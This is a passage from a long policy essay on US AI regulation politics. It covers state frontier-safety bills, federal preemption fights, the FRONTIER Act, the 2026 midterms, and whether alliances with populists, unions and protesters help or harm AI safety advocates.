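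According to Variety, Newsom agreed that the threats were real but wrote that he did not believe the bill was "the best approach". He wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, and he objected that the bill left out smaller models used in risky settings. Opponents had also built a mixed coalition. In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* (2024), groups from "across the ideological spectrum" complained that the bill regulated how companies develop models. They acknowledged that its supporters had made several amendments in good faith, but they still opposed it.

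### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of President Trump's budget bill. The Senate's version applied the ban to states that took a share of $500 million in broadband money. *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025) lists the opponents as consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups, religious organizations, state legislators and attorneys general.

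The coalition's members were protecting different state laws. Child-safety groups wanted states to stay free to regulate chatbots and social media. Musicians had won a law in Tennessee against unauthorized copies of their voices. Many conservatives thought the federal government should not overrule the states. AI safety groups wanted to save two frontier-model bills then pending in California and New York.

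Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, spoke for the first three of these groups but not the fourth. On June 29, she agreed to a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, who was leading the push for the ban. The ban would last five years instead of ten and exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's names, images and likenesses. Axios (2025) quoted her as pleased that the new text would spare laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals". She also dropped her plan to strip the ban from the bill.

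The exemption in the text was narrower than this. Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing* reproduces it. It covered "generally applicable" laws, such as those on child safety and a person's likeness, but only where they dealt with AI "without undue or disproportionate burden". Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that a company sued over an addictive algorithm would call the lawsuit an undue burden. A law requiring chatbots to disclose that they aren't human might get no protection, since it applied only to AI. Cantwell's reading of the exemption is natural, though she opposed the whole ban and had reason to read it harshly.

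A state law on frontier models had even less chance of qualifying, because it would apply only to AI developers and resembled nothing on the list of examples. If the deal had held, safety groups would have lost their laws, while the senator who spoke for children and musicians would have claimed a victory.

The deal lasted about a day. Critics quickly attacked the phrase about burdens, Axios (2025) reported. Blackburn withdrew, saying the provision could still let technology companies "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". On Monday evening she joined Cantwell, the Republican Susan Collins and the Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the ban entirely, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate passed it early on Tuesday, with only Senator Thom Tillis voting against it.

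The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Axios had calculated that the amendment would need four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. After the deal collapsed, Cruz himself urged senators to remove the ban, so most of the 99 were voting on a question that was already settled. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* reports that he blamed "outside interests" and said his compromise had protected children and artists.

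Blackburn thought the exemption was too weak for the people she represented, and she gave no sign of having left the deal over frontier safety. She said she would accept preemption later if Congress first passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. She might have stayed if Cruz had been willing to drop the phrase about burdens. By March 2026, *Trump’s federal AI policy framework aims to undercut state laws* (2026) was describing her as the White House's most notable congressional ally on preemption.

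Safety groups deserve little credit for the vote. Leicht credits popular opposition that Blackburn and Steve Bannon channeled, and thinks PauseAI's contribution was tiny by comparison. Hendrix's list of opponents includes no AI safety group. But safety groups gained as much as anyone from the vote, because the bills they cared about most were still pending.

### What the states passed

Wiener came back in 2025 with a smaller bill, SB 53. Encode and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, sponsored it with the Secure AI Project, a safety group. It makes the largest developers publish their plans for preventing a catastrophe, report serious incidents to the state, and leave employees free to report dangers. It also sets up a group to plan CalCompute. Newsom signed it on September 29, a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

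SB 53 left out much of the original safety content. It doesn't require a company to hold back a dangerous model, and before it passed, legislators removed a requirement for outside audits. The bill followed the advice of an expert panel that Newsom appointed after the veto, and this probably did more to get it signed than any change in who supported it.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its supporters included AI researchers worried about extinction and a group of more than 150 parents, some of whom blamed chatbots or social media for their children's deaths. In December the parents asked Governor Kathy Hochul to sign the bill without changes. She signed it later that month, after legislators agreed to remove the ban, which was the bill's strongest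 safety provision, and to bring the rest close to California's law. The parents' support may still have helped the act become law.

Illinois then went further than either state, with a bill that borrowed from both laws and added independent audits of whether developers follow their own plans. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that the bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support. It is now the first American law to require annual independent safety audits of frontier companies (Trahan, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). The audits that California had dropped became law in Illinois within a year, so a safety group that gives up a provision to get a bill signed may still win it in another state.

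### The White House's offers

Supporters of preemption kept trying after the Senate vote. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republican leaders were circulating new language in November 2025. When the White House couldn't get a ban into the annual defense bill, President Trump signed an executive order instead.

The December 11 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. It also told the president's advisers to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI.

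These exemptions apply only to the draft law. The order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one. The White House promised not to target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, ABC News reported, but the order doesn't contain that promise. The list of exemptions doesn't include artists, although the order's opening section says that a national framework should ensure "copyrights are respected". Frontier safety laws aren't on the list either, and another section calls for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones.

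The administration published its recommendations in March 2026. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had summed up its priorities as "5 Cs". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) gives these as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, a list that does not include catastrophic risk.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) made its most concrete offer to parents. Chatbots that children are likely to use would need age checks and features to reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation. But states would keep only their "generally applicable" child protection laws, the same limit that had caused trouble in Blackburn's deal, so a state law written specifically for chatbots might not survive. The framework also recommended that Congress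 avoid "open-ended liability" for companies.

The framework would let communities near data centers keep their zoning powers, and it asks Congress to make sure new data centers don't raise household electricity bills. In return, developers would get faster federal permits. Artists got the least. The framework asks Congress to "consider" a federal law on digital replicas and a way for rights holders to bargain collectively, but the administration says it believes training on copyrighted work is legal and asks Congress to leave that question to the courts.

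On catastrophic risk, the framework recommends that national security agencies have enough expertise to understand frontier models and plan for any problems, but it places no duty on the companies that build the models. It opposes creating a new federal body to write AI rules. Under the framework, states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", which would rule out laws like SB 53.

The table compares how these proposals and the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July 2026, would affect state laws on four subjects.

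| Proposal | Child safety | Artists' likenesses | Data center siting | Frontier AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackburn–Cruz deal | Spared, unless too burdensome | Spared, unless too burdensome | Not mentioned | Blocked for five years |
| Executive order's plan for a law | Spared | Not mentioned | Spared | Not spared |
| White House framework | Spared if generally applicable | Not mentioned | Spared | Overridden |
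| FRONTIER Act | Spared | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Replaced by federal rules |

None of the four proposals would leave state frontier safety laws in place. Exemptions for other laws can therefore split a coalition. Suppose preemption is three votes short in the Senate, and five of the senators against it object only because it would override child-safety laws. Its supporters exempt those laws, the five switch sides, and preemption passes. Nobody has changed their mind about frontier models, and the parents' groups haven't betrayed anyone, because they never promised to protect a law on frontier models.

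The White House may have had simpler motives, since laws that protect children are popular. Whatever the motive, safety groups would be left to fight preemption alone. They are also the easiest partner to leave out, because the companies that want preemption care much more about rules on how they develop models than about where a county allows data centers.

So far the offers haven't worked. Congress had not passed a preemption law by early December 2026, and states introduced more AI bills this year than last. The clearest retreat was in Colorado, and it hurt AI ethics advocates more than safety advocates. The state's 2024 law required companies to guard against discrimination by AI systems that make important decisions. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department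 sued over it. In May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, complained that the replacement removed many of the original testing and safety requirements. But Colorado's politicians had been trying to soften the law since they passed it, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

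### The FRONTIER Act

The White House had offered safety advocates almost nothing in exchange for giving up their state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered much more. Their first attempt, a wide-ranging June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed parts of it, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

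In July they introduced the part about catastrophic risk separately as the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Rep. Jay Obernolte wanted a single national standard that would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to a press release from his office. Trahan wanted binding safety rules. Each got much of what they wanted.

The safety rules are stronger than anything in SB 53. Large developers would have to publish safety plans that met federal minimum requirements and pass a yearly audit. The largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were good enough, and give it access to unredacted records. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development, its release or the company's internal use of it. Violating a suspension order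 could cost $10 million a day.

In exchange, states would lose the power to impose new duties on AI developers to disclose information about catastrophic risks, have outsiders audit those risks, or report incidents. The *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as the laws this is "aimed at".

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would leave almost everyone else's laws in place. It spares laws that protect minors, including those written specifically for AI, which the White House framework might not spare. It also spares general laws, rules for a state's own use of AI, and rules for businesses that use AI systems rather than build them, so a state could still regulate how employers use software to fire people. California's law on training data would probably stand too, because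 the bill overrides disclosure rules only where they concern catastrophic risk.

A parents' group or a union that fought preemption in 2025 would therefore have little reason to fight this version. That makes the bill easier to pass, but safety groups could expect little help opposing it if they decided the bargain was bad. Whether it is bad depends on who runs the Commerce Department. A secretary who took the risks seriously would have powers that no state has, but one who didn't could leave them unused, and states couldn't compensate by requiring stricter audits. State attorneys general could enforce the publication and audit rules, but only the secretary could stop a model. Section 9 doesn't expire, whereas the ban in the June draft would have ended after three years.

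Trahan has since moved toward the states' position. Broadband Breakfast reports that on November 19 she called for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. For example, if federal law gave companies three days to report an incident, a state could require a report within one day but could not allow ten. Courts would have to decide harder cases, such as whether a state law that requires a report sooner but in less detail protects people more.

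### The next Congress

The FRONTIER Act had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on it after the House sent it to committee on July 23. Democrats take control of both chambers in January, and Trahan plans a stronger version. In her December essay, she proposes placing independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and requiring developers to report near misses. Her plan would also let the government order specific fixes, or pause a model if its developer failed to reduce a catastrophic risk enough. She calls the original bill's safety rules "table stakes", although a few months earlier they had seemed the best Democrats could hope for.

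Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill in the first few months of 2027 that is stronger than the original FRONTIER Act, with narrower preemption and government approval for the most powerful models. The day after the election, he thought Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, or 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House to override a veto. Hashim thinks Trump might sign such a bill, but admits that nothing about him is certain.

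The need for Trump's signature gives supporters of preemption another chance to bargain. He could insist on overriding state frontier AI laws completely, as his framework recommends, and in return offer age checks for chatbots and protection from higher electricity bills. Democrats who had campaigned on child safety and electricity bills might find that hard to refuse.

They could also divide without his help. Some support the safety lobby's demands, but Irwin and colleagues describe another group that would rather start with easier measures, such as limits on addictive features for children. A party insider told them, "There is no plan. It's just various tribes warring in the dark." If the easier measures passed first in a separate bill, child-safety groups would already have much of what they wanted when the frontier bill came up for a vote, as the actors did when Newsom considered SB 1047.

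### Is blocking easier than writing?

Mixed coalitions are likely to be better at stopping bills than at passing them. The partners only have to agree that a bill is bad to oppose it together, but to pass one they have to agree on a text and get it through committees, two chambers and a governor or president. At each stage, someone can remove the part that only one partner cares about.

Broad opposition stopped federal preemption of state AI laws in July 2025 and kept it out of the defense bill that winter. SB 1047, the most ambitious safety bill with broad support, died. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law passed, but they were weaker than SB 1047 in important ways. It isn't clear that allies had anything to do with that. The expert panel shaped SB 53, and Governor Hochul weakened the RAISE Act against the wishes of the parents who supported it. No ally traded away safety provisions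 in either bill to get something for itself.

Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one for everyone, including the opponents of AI safety. SB 1047's critics succeeded because they needed to persuade only one governor. Any alliance defending the status quo would have this advantage, whether or not it was mixed.

Successful blocking doesn't last, either. In the year after the 99 to 1 vote, supporters of preemption tried again through the defense bill, the executive order, the White House framework and the three-year ban in the June draft. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission also argued in a proposed policy statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state AI laws. Opponents had to organize again for each attempt. But SB 53 has been in force since January, and its supporters don't have to win a new vote every few months to keep it.

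These cases can't settle whether mixed support helps a bill. There are only about half a dozen, and they aren't independent, because many had the same sponsors and opponents and legislators copied each other's bills. Public opinion was also turning against AI throughout this period. A fair test would compare similar bills with and without mixed support. SB 1047 and SB 53 are the closest to such a pair, but they differ far more in what they required than in who sponsored them.

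The cases also don't show how allies would respond to a well-written exemption. Blackburn is the only prominent ally who accepted an offer, and she backed out because it was poorly worded. The FRONTIER Act's exemption for laws that protect minors is much clearer, but no committee has voted on the bill yet.

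## Do allies make AI safety partisan or damage its credibility?

The FRONTIER Act had as many Republican sponsors as Democratic ones, and a stronger version will still need support from at least a few Republican senators. Safety advocates therefore have to consider how Republicans will see them when they share a platform with Bernie Sanders or a teachers' union. Some also worry that allies will make them look like extremists, hidden backers of a fake protest movement, or people who will repeat any claim that hurts an AI company.

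### The example of climate policy

An AI law that only Democrats supported could be as easy to undo as the clean energy tax credits in the Inflation Reduction Act. Climate change was a less partisan issue in 2008, when Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat, and Newt Gingrich, a Republican, made a television advertisement together calling for action on it, and the Republican presidential nominee, John McCain, wanted to cap carbon emissions. Three years later, Gingrich was running for president and called the advertisement the dumbest thing he had done in years. No Republican voted for the Inflation Reduction Act when Congress passed it in 2022, and in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of its clean energy tax credits early.

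Some safety advocates fear that ties to left populists will make AI safety a partisan issue. Most voters know little about frontier models, so they judge the issue by whether they like the politicians who raise it. If Sanders is the most famous person warning that humans could lose control of AI, a Republican voter may decide that this is a left-wing worry before hearing any argument for it. A few advocates conclude that safety groups should stop campaigning on the left and spend their time on Republican politicians instead.

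The comparison with climate has limits. Cutting carbon emissions threatened coal and oil jobs in places that vote Republican, whereas testing frontier models would mostly burden a few companies in California. Fossil fuel companies also spent decades paying for campaigns against climate policy, so environmentalists' alliances with the left were only one cause of the partisan split.

Safety advocates have had almost the same argument about the right. Some want to court national conservatives, who are nationalist, often religious, and distrustful of both Silicon Valley and international institutions. They fear mass unemployment, chatbots that addict children, and rule by technology executives with no loyalty to their country. They also doubt that Americans should accept these harms to beat China. An advocate who mainly wants companies to stop building superintelligence may not care why someone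 else wants the same thing.

Critics of this plan point out that most of these complaints are about how people use AI, and that banning chatbots from schools wouldn't make a frontier model any safer. They doubt that people who want to leave the United Nations would support a treaty with China to limit computing power. They also suspect that some of the anger is about chatbots' political opinions and would fade if companies made the chatbots more conservative. Supporters reply that allies don't have to agree about everything. They used to add that conservatives held most of the power in Washington. That is less true since the midterms, though Trump can still veto a bill.

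### What voters in each party think

So far, voters are much less divided over AI than over climate change. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling center that the Associated Press runs with the University of Chicago. Majorities in both parties thought AI was moving too quickly. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans. The parties differed more over whether the government should prioritize limiting environmental harm. That is a warning for safety groups, because some of their most likely allies object to AI mainly for its environmental harm.

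In another September poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), 1,007 likely voters said whether they would put safety or innovation first. The table combines the two polls.

| Response | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | 76% | 54% |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 73% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 86% | 18% |

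The parties are only seven points apart on safety, though "safety" could have meant deepfakes or child protection to many respondents. The gap grows to 68 points when the question mentions Trump. But Republicans don't simply follow him on AI. In the same poll, 77 percent of them approved of his performance as president, while only 40 percent approved of his AI policy and 42 percent weren't sure. A Republican senator would therefore risk less by breaking with Trump over AI than over most other issues.

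Neither party had a clear lead in public trust on AI before the midterms. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent of adults trusted Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

### The November midterms

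Safety advocates planned to keep AI safety bipartisan. The Public First network, which Anthropic largely funds, backed candidates in both parties who supported rules for frontier companies. The populist groups Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance mostly attacked Republicans. The industry's Leading the Future network backed opponents of strict regulation in both parties. The table gives the general-election results that Gage lists.

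| Group | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Backed four Democrats | All won |
| Public First | Backed five Republicans | One won |
| Tomorrow Together | Opposed six Republicans | All lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | All lost |
| Leading the Future | Backed Republicans in three competitive races | All lost |

The winning Democrats backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53. Gage credits the two populist groups with defeating 11 of 11 targets, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so only ten people lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First calling the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

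But anyone who knew only these candidates' parties could have predicted nearly all of the results. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Hashim calls their victory, by some measures, the party's best since Watergate. The AI money may have mattered little. In Florida's 25th district, for example, the industry network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Scott Singer, the Republican backed by Public First. The only Republican on Public First's list who won, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, was running against an independent, and the cryptocurrency industry spent almost $13.5 million to help him.

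A perfect record is also easier to get than it sounds. Nine of the populist groups' ten targets were Republicans. If each had an even chance of losing, the chance of all nine losing would be 1 in 512. But if the wave gave each a 90 percent chance of losing, that chance would be almost 40 percent, even if the groups' advertisements changed nobody's vote. The tenth loss is harder to attribute to the wave because Jimmy Gomez was a Democrat, but he had nearly lost his Los Angeles seat before.

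*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how a political committee can build a good record by choosing races its candidates are likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. It could still claim a success rate of about 92 percent. Populist groups improve their records in the same way when they attack vulnerable Republicans in a bad year for the party.

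Reporters disagree about how much AI contributed to the Democratic wave. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centers helped Democrats win, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the wave at least partly to anxiety about technology. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the AP Voter Poll found most voters exhausted and exasperated by Trump, according to PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026). Someone already planning to vote against Republicans for that reason could easily have told a pollster that AI was a major factor too. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Irwin and colleagues take a middle view, that AI probably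 touched on issues that did decide votes, such as the economy and anger about corruption.

Primaries offer a cleaner test because the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing between parties can't decide the result. The most expensive fight over AI was in a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where rival AI interests spent $27 million for and against Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. He lost to Micah Lasher, who told the AI companies in his victory speech that he wouldn't be taking his cues "from either of you", as Fortune (2026) reported. One primary is limited evidence, but it suggests that opponents can attack a candidate for having the support of the safety side's super PACs.

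Left populists don't necessarily see safety groups as part of their movement, either. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Sanders's adviser Faiz Shakir accused traditional safety advocates of "coziness around AI development", and that safety advocates and progressives were at odds in primaries in North Carolina and California. Republicans may struggle to portray AI safety as part of the populist left while left populists complain that safety advocates are too close to Anthropic.

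The midterms still left safety groups more dependent on Democrats. Most of the Republicans that Public First supported won't be in Congress, and Democrats now want the issue for themselves. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes an analysis that counted more than 130 federal and governors' races in which Democrats ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers. *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together spent $6.5 million on the midterms and is starting a $1.1 million research project on how to talk to voters about AI before 2028. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty said the issue was "a jump ball" when the campaign began and that Trump had since given Democrats the lead.

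If Flaherty is right, Trump has done more to make AI partisan than any safety group's choice of allies. Safety advocates can't do much about that, but it changes which allies are useful. A religious organization or parents' group that Republican senators listen to could add a lot, while another Democratic group adds little because the party already wants to regulate AI. Ron DeSantis, whom ABC News names as the most notable Republican to distance himself from Trump's position, did so partly out of concern for children.

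### When support looks manufactured

Politicians may also discount public support if they think someone paid for it. Leicht argues that when 5,000 people call a senator because they are worried about AI, she cares mainly because they probably represent far more people who feel the same way and haven't called. If she learns that a foundation paid organizers to find the callers and tell them what to say, she can no longer infer much from the calls about what anyone else thinks.

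Leicht thinks the 99 to 1 vote against preemption could have gone differently if safety funders had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right. Senators believed the opposition was genuine, and supporters of preemption had no good answer to it. If the funders had built such a movement, those supporters could have traced the phone calls to senators back to them. He adds that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where safety money goes and dismiss advice they can link to the major donors. He expects that once these officials catch one sponsored movement, they will also dismiss people who became worried about AI on their own.

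Humans First has since become the kind of project he warned about. Anyone who wants to call the data center protests artificial can now cite that project's origins in the Center for AI Safety, even though most of the protesters had local complaints.

The industry has the same problem. Build American AI, a pro-industry group, advertises a list of more than 500,000 supporters, and Transformer found that it spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to recruit them. Genuine support is more valuable when groups buy their lists of supporters, which gives advocates a reason to be careful with it.

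Leicht's argument is weaker where politicians have other ways to learn what the public thinks. A random sample of adults will include very few people whom a safety group has organized, so a senator who distrusts the calls her office gets can look at the AP-NORC poll. She can also look at local votes against data centers. But polls don't show how much people care, so a senator who wants to know whether voters will punish her still has to judge by who calls and who turns up.

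The argument also applies more to building a movement than to joining one. National Nurses United has its own dues, elected leaders and history of protest. If it asks Congress to freeze AI development, nobody can plausibly say that a safety foundation invented the union. But the nurses' campaign could still lose credibility if safety donors quietly paid for it. Earlier this year, some child-safety groups left the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition when they learned that OpenAI was funding it, according to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*. If the funding had been disclosed from the start, those groups might have refused to join, but the coalition would have avoided a public walkout.

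### Violence and the radical flank

Leicht also fears that protests will damage the experts' credibility. Few people know the arguments for AI safety well, so a protest that makes the news can shape how everyone else sees the whole field. Opponents will then use the protesters' worst moments against researchers who had nothing to do with the protest. He recalls how much the field suffered from its connection to Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and donor who went to prison for fraud, although few news stories about him dealt with AI.

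The most serious test so far came on April 10, 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer reports that officers found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. The man had written online about the risk of human extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. Within two days, police also arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to him, for shooting at the house.

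PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Others in AI safety also quickly condemned the attack. Many people outside the field did not, and some Reddit and Instagram users joked about it or asked how to contribute to bail.

The suspect apparently got his ideas from AI safety advocates' own warnings, so avoiding unions and environmentalists would not have prevented the attack. But the reaction to it shows a risk in recruiting from a wider public. If a group recruits people who hate AI executives, some of them will think the executives deserve to be attacked, and reporters will find those members.

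Safety organizations had already begun to distance themselves from violent language. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, who now argues for reaching the topic of extinction risk by "side roads", a little over two weeks after hiring him as its director of public engagement. People had found podcast clips in which he said the public should burn down AI companies' labs in response to the AI race. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI down.

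Sociologists call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank, and it doesn't always hurt the moderates. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate faction and a second faction in the same movement. The researchers described the moderates the same way each time but varied the other faction's tactics and aims.

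Participants supported the moderates more when the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, but radical aims did not have this effect. The tactics seem to have raised support by making the moderates look less radical in comparison, so that participants identified with them more.

Some safety advocates hope that a demand to halt all frontier development, or to ban new data centers, will make a testing law look mild by comparison. The experiments don't support that hope, because the contrast came from the radicals' tactics rather than the extent of their demands. No responsible group can use the finding about tactics, because it would have to hope that somebody else breaks the law.

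*Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and Ozden, 2024) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It reports a survey of more than 1,400 people in Britain before and after the group Just Stop Oil disrupted London's orbital motorway in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group. However, *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Chloe Kovacheff and two of the researchers from the 2022 experiments, found that extreme protests reduce support for the movement that carries them out, so a moderate group can gain supporters while its cause loses them.

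The moderates also have to be clearly separate from the radicals. Participants in the experiments read about two distinct factions, and Friends of the Earth and Just Stop Oil have different names, histories and members. Leicht doubts that AI safety groups could achieve this separation, because the same few donors fund many of them and a safety organization may have set up the protest group itself. A congressional aide who reads that a think tank and a protest group share a funder won't see a contrast between them. By this standard, a nurses' union is a safer partner than a protest group that a safety organization created, because nobody would confuse the nurses with the researchers.

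### Telling the truth about water

Some of the claims that bring people to data center protests are false, and Masley thinks safety advocates have more to lose than most people by repeating them. Safety advocates already ask the public to believe something that sounds absurd, that machines might take control of the world within a few decades. Nobody can check that today, but people can check whether a chatbot uses a bottle of water for every question. If a safety group gets the water use wrong and doesn't seem to care, a sensible person will assume that it treats the evidence about extinction the same way.

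Masley thinks AI is at a stage similar to nuclear physics in the 1930s, after physicists discovered the neutron. If someone had realized then that nuclear weapons were possible and had used tricks to win people over to one theory about the danger, he argues, people with other theories would have used tricks of their own. By the time the bomb arrived, everyone would have been too attached to their own side to change their minds as the facts came in. He admits that he probably has many blind spots, so he wants a debate in which people can correct him.

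He also worries that a campaign built on bad statistics will attract people who don't check statistics, while AI safety depends on careful judgment about uncertain questions. People who believe the water claims also tend to believe that AI is useless. Someone who thinks each chatbot question seriously harms the environment is less likely to try a chatbot, and so less likely to notice how fast the models are improving.

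Masley says he knows of no AI safety group that spreads the false claims. He says most of the groups he knows will patiently explain why the claims are wrong, and nobody senior in the field has asked him to keep quiet to help slow AI down. He may not hear about every local campaign, and he has an interest in defending his own community, but he has followed the subject closely, so his testimony is some evidence.

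His standard is harder to apply in a coalition than in a blog post. Suppose a safety group joins a march and the next speaker says that data centers are draining the state's rivers. The group hasn't lied, but a newspaper photograph will show its banner behind the speaker. It could correct the speaker and annoy its partners, or stay silent and seem to agree. A joint letter is worse, because the group signs every sentence in it. The group also has to avoid overcorrecting, because data centers do strain the water supply in a few places. A safety advocate who told residents of The Dalles, Oregon, that they had nothing to worry about would also be wrong.

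It isn't clear that the public rewards this kind of honesty. One reader replied to Masley that critics make things up about effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good, many of whom work on AI safety) no matter how careful effective altruists are. But honesty may still help safety advocates, because much of their influence comes from legislators and officials who rely on them for technical advice and have staff who check it.

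### The cost of staying out

Isolation has also hurt safety advocates' reputation, so avoiding allies isn't enough to protect it. In a survey that Transformer cites, 17 prominent people in AI safety named the field's biggest mistakes, and being too insular was among the most common answers. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that outsiders struggle to know how far to trust the field's stated motives, since acting on them often leads to the same results as seeking power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, asked what people would think if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people deeply worried about climate change. An alliance with a union or a church might reassure people who suspect that AI safety is a project of the AI companies.

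Alex McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will write AI laws with or without safety advocates. Transformer argues that safety advocates' preference for private meetings has already left a vacuum, which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalized individuals have been filling. *AI populism's safety problem* is far more critical of Sanders's data center bill but reaches a similar conclusion. It says it is optimistic, "if not naive", to expect strong laws from quiet work with experts in the current political climate.

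McCoy's reply is most convincing on partisanship. Democrats will keep claiming AI as their issue and Trump will probably keep opposing regulation, whatever safety groups do. A group that withdrew from politics to stay neutral would lose its chance to find Republicans who disagree with him. The reply is a much weaker defense of secretly funding a protest or sharing a platform with people who talk about burning down laboratories, because a safety group can take part in politics without doing either.

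## Do these alliances entrench the largest AI companies?

Rules or costs entrench the largest AI companies when they protect those companies from competitors. People often suspect Anthropic of wanting rules its competitors can't afford, because it is both a frontier AI company and one of the biggest donors to campaigns for AI safety rules. Alliances with artists and environmentalists could add to the problem, because artists demand copyright fees and environmentalists demand data center bans, and a giant company might cope with either more easily than a startup.

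### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle took a government job reviewing proposed regulations, and was surprised to find that some companies were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Two groups supported these laws without having to meet or agree on anything else. Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted no legal competition on Sundays.

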